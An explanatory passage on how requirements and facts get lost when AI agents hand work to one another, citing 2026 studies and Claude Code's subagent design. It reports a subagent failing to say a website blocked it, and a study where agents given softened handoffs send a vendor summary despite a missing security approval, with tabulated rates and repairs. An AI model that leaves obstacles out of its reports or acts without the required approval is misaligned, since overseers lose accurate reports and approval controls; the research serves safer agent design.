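Information can also be lost when an agent reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead agent that asked another agent for economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, but the second agent didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending it back to the same page.

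Some coding tools can give a subagent more than the brief. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits everything in the main agent's context. A fork can therefore check the user's own words, but it also inherits any mistakes in the conversation. Ordinary subagents can delegate further, up to three layers deep by default, which matches the number of rewrites in the opening calculation.

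A careful brief also can't contain what its writer hasn't understood. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents that had to work out a rule over several shifts, each leaving a note for the next. Early agents left out observations that they didn't yet understand but that later agents needed to find the rule. Keeping the full record worked best, followed by writing a longer summary. Giving the writer more elaborate instructions didn't make up for the lack of either. Zeng's precise instruction probably worked because every fact in the brief was already explicit. A user's remark that their sister is a light sleeper may seem irrelevant until an agent has to choose between a front room and a back room.

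### Requirements that lose their force

A requirement can also be mentioned at every handoff and still stop affecting the result. "The hotel must cost under $200" might become "the user would like to stay near $200." A checklist that looks for the budget would find it in both versions. Polishing makes this more likely because it tends to remove features such as capital letters, repeated punctuation and intensifiers, which *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) lists as excessive. In a request, those may be the only signs of which requirement matters most.

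*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in office tasks. In one example, an agent must send a vendor summary before a deadline, but a security review has not approved it. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the missing approval blocks the task. The handoff message then describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent mentions the missing approval but tries to send the summary anyway.

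When the handoff stated the block directly, no agent took a forbidden action. The table shows what happened under some of the other conditions.

| Handoff | Block weakened or lost | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Responsibility left to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary after several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

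These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary systems fail. The researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the block, and a single response produced the whole simulated sequence of handoffs, so the 97.2% doesn't come from a chain of separate models. A handoff could also count as weakened for leaving out who could give approval. The acting agent's default policy was to trust the handoff and not to stop because of caveats.

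Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged handoffs by restoring four details: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do meanwhile. The share of agents that recognized the block rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. STATEFORGE's list of current requirements might therefore work better if it also recorded which ones are absolute.

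Telling the acting agent to check its authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6% but did not repair the handoff. That would be enough if the agent were the last in the chain. If it passed the same note to another agent without the instruction to check, the note would still make the approval look like a formality.
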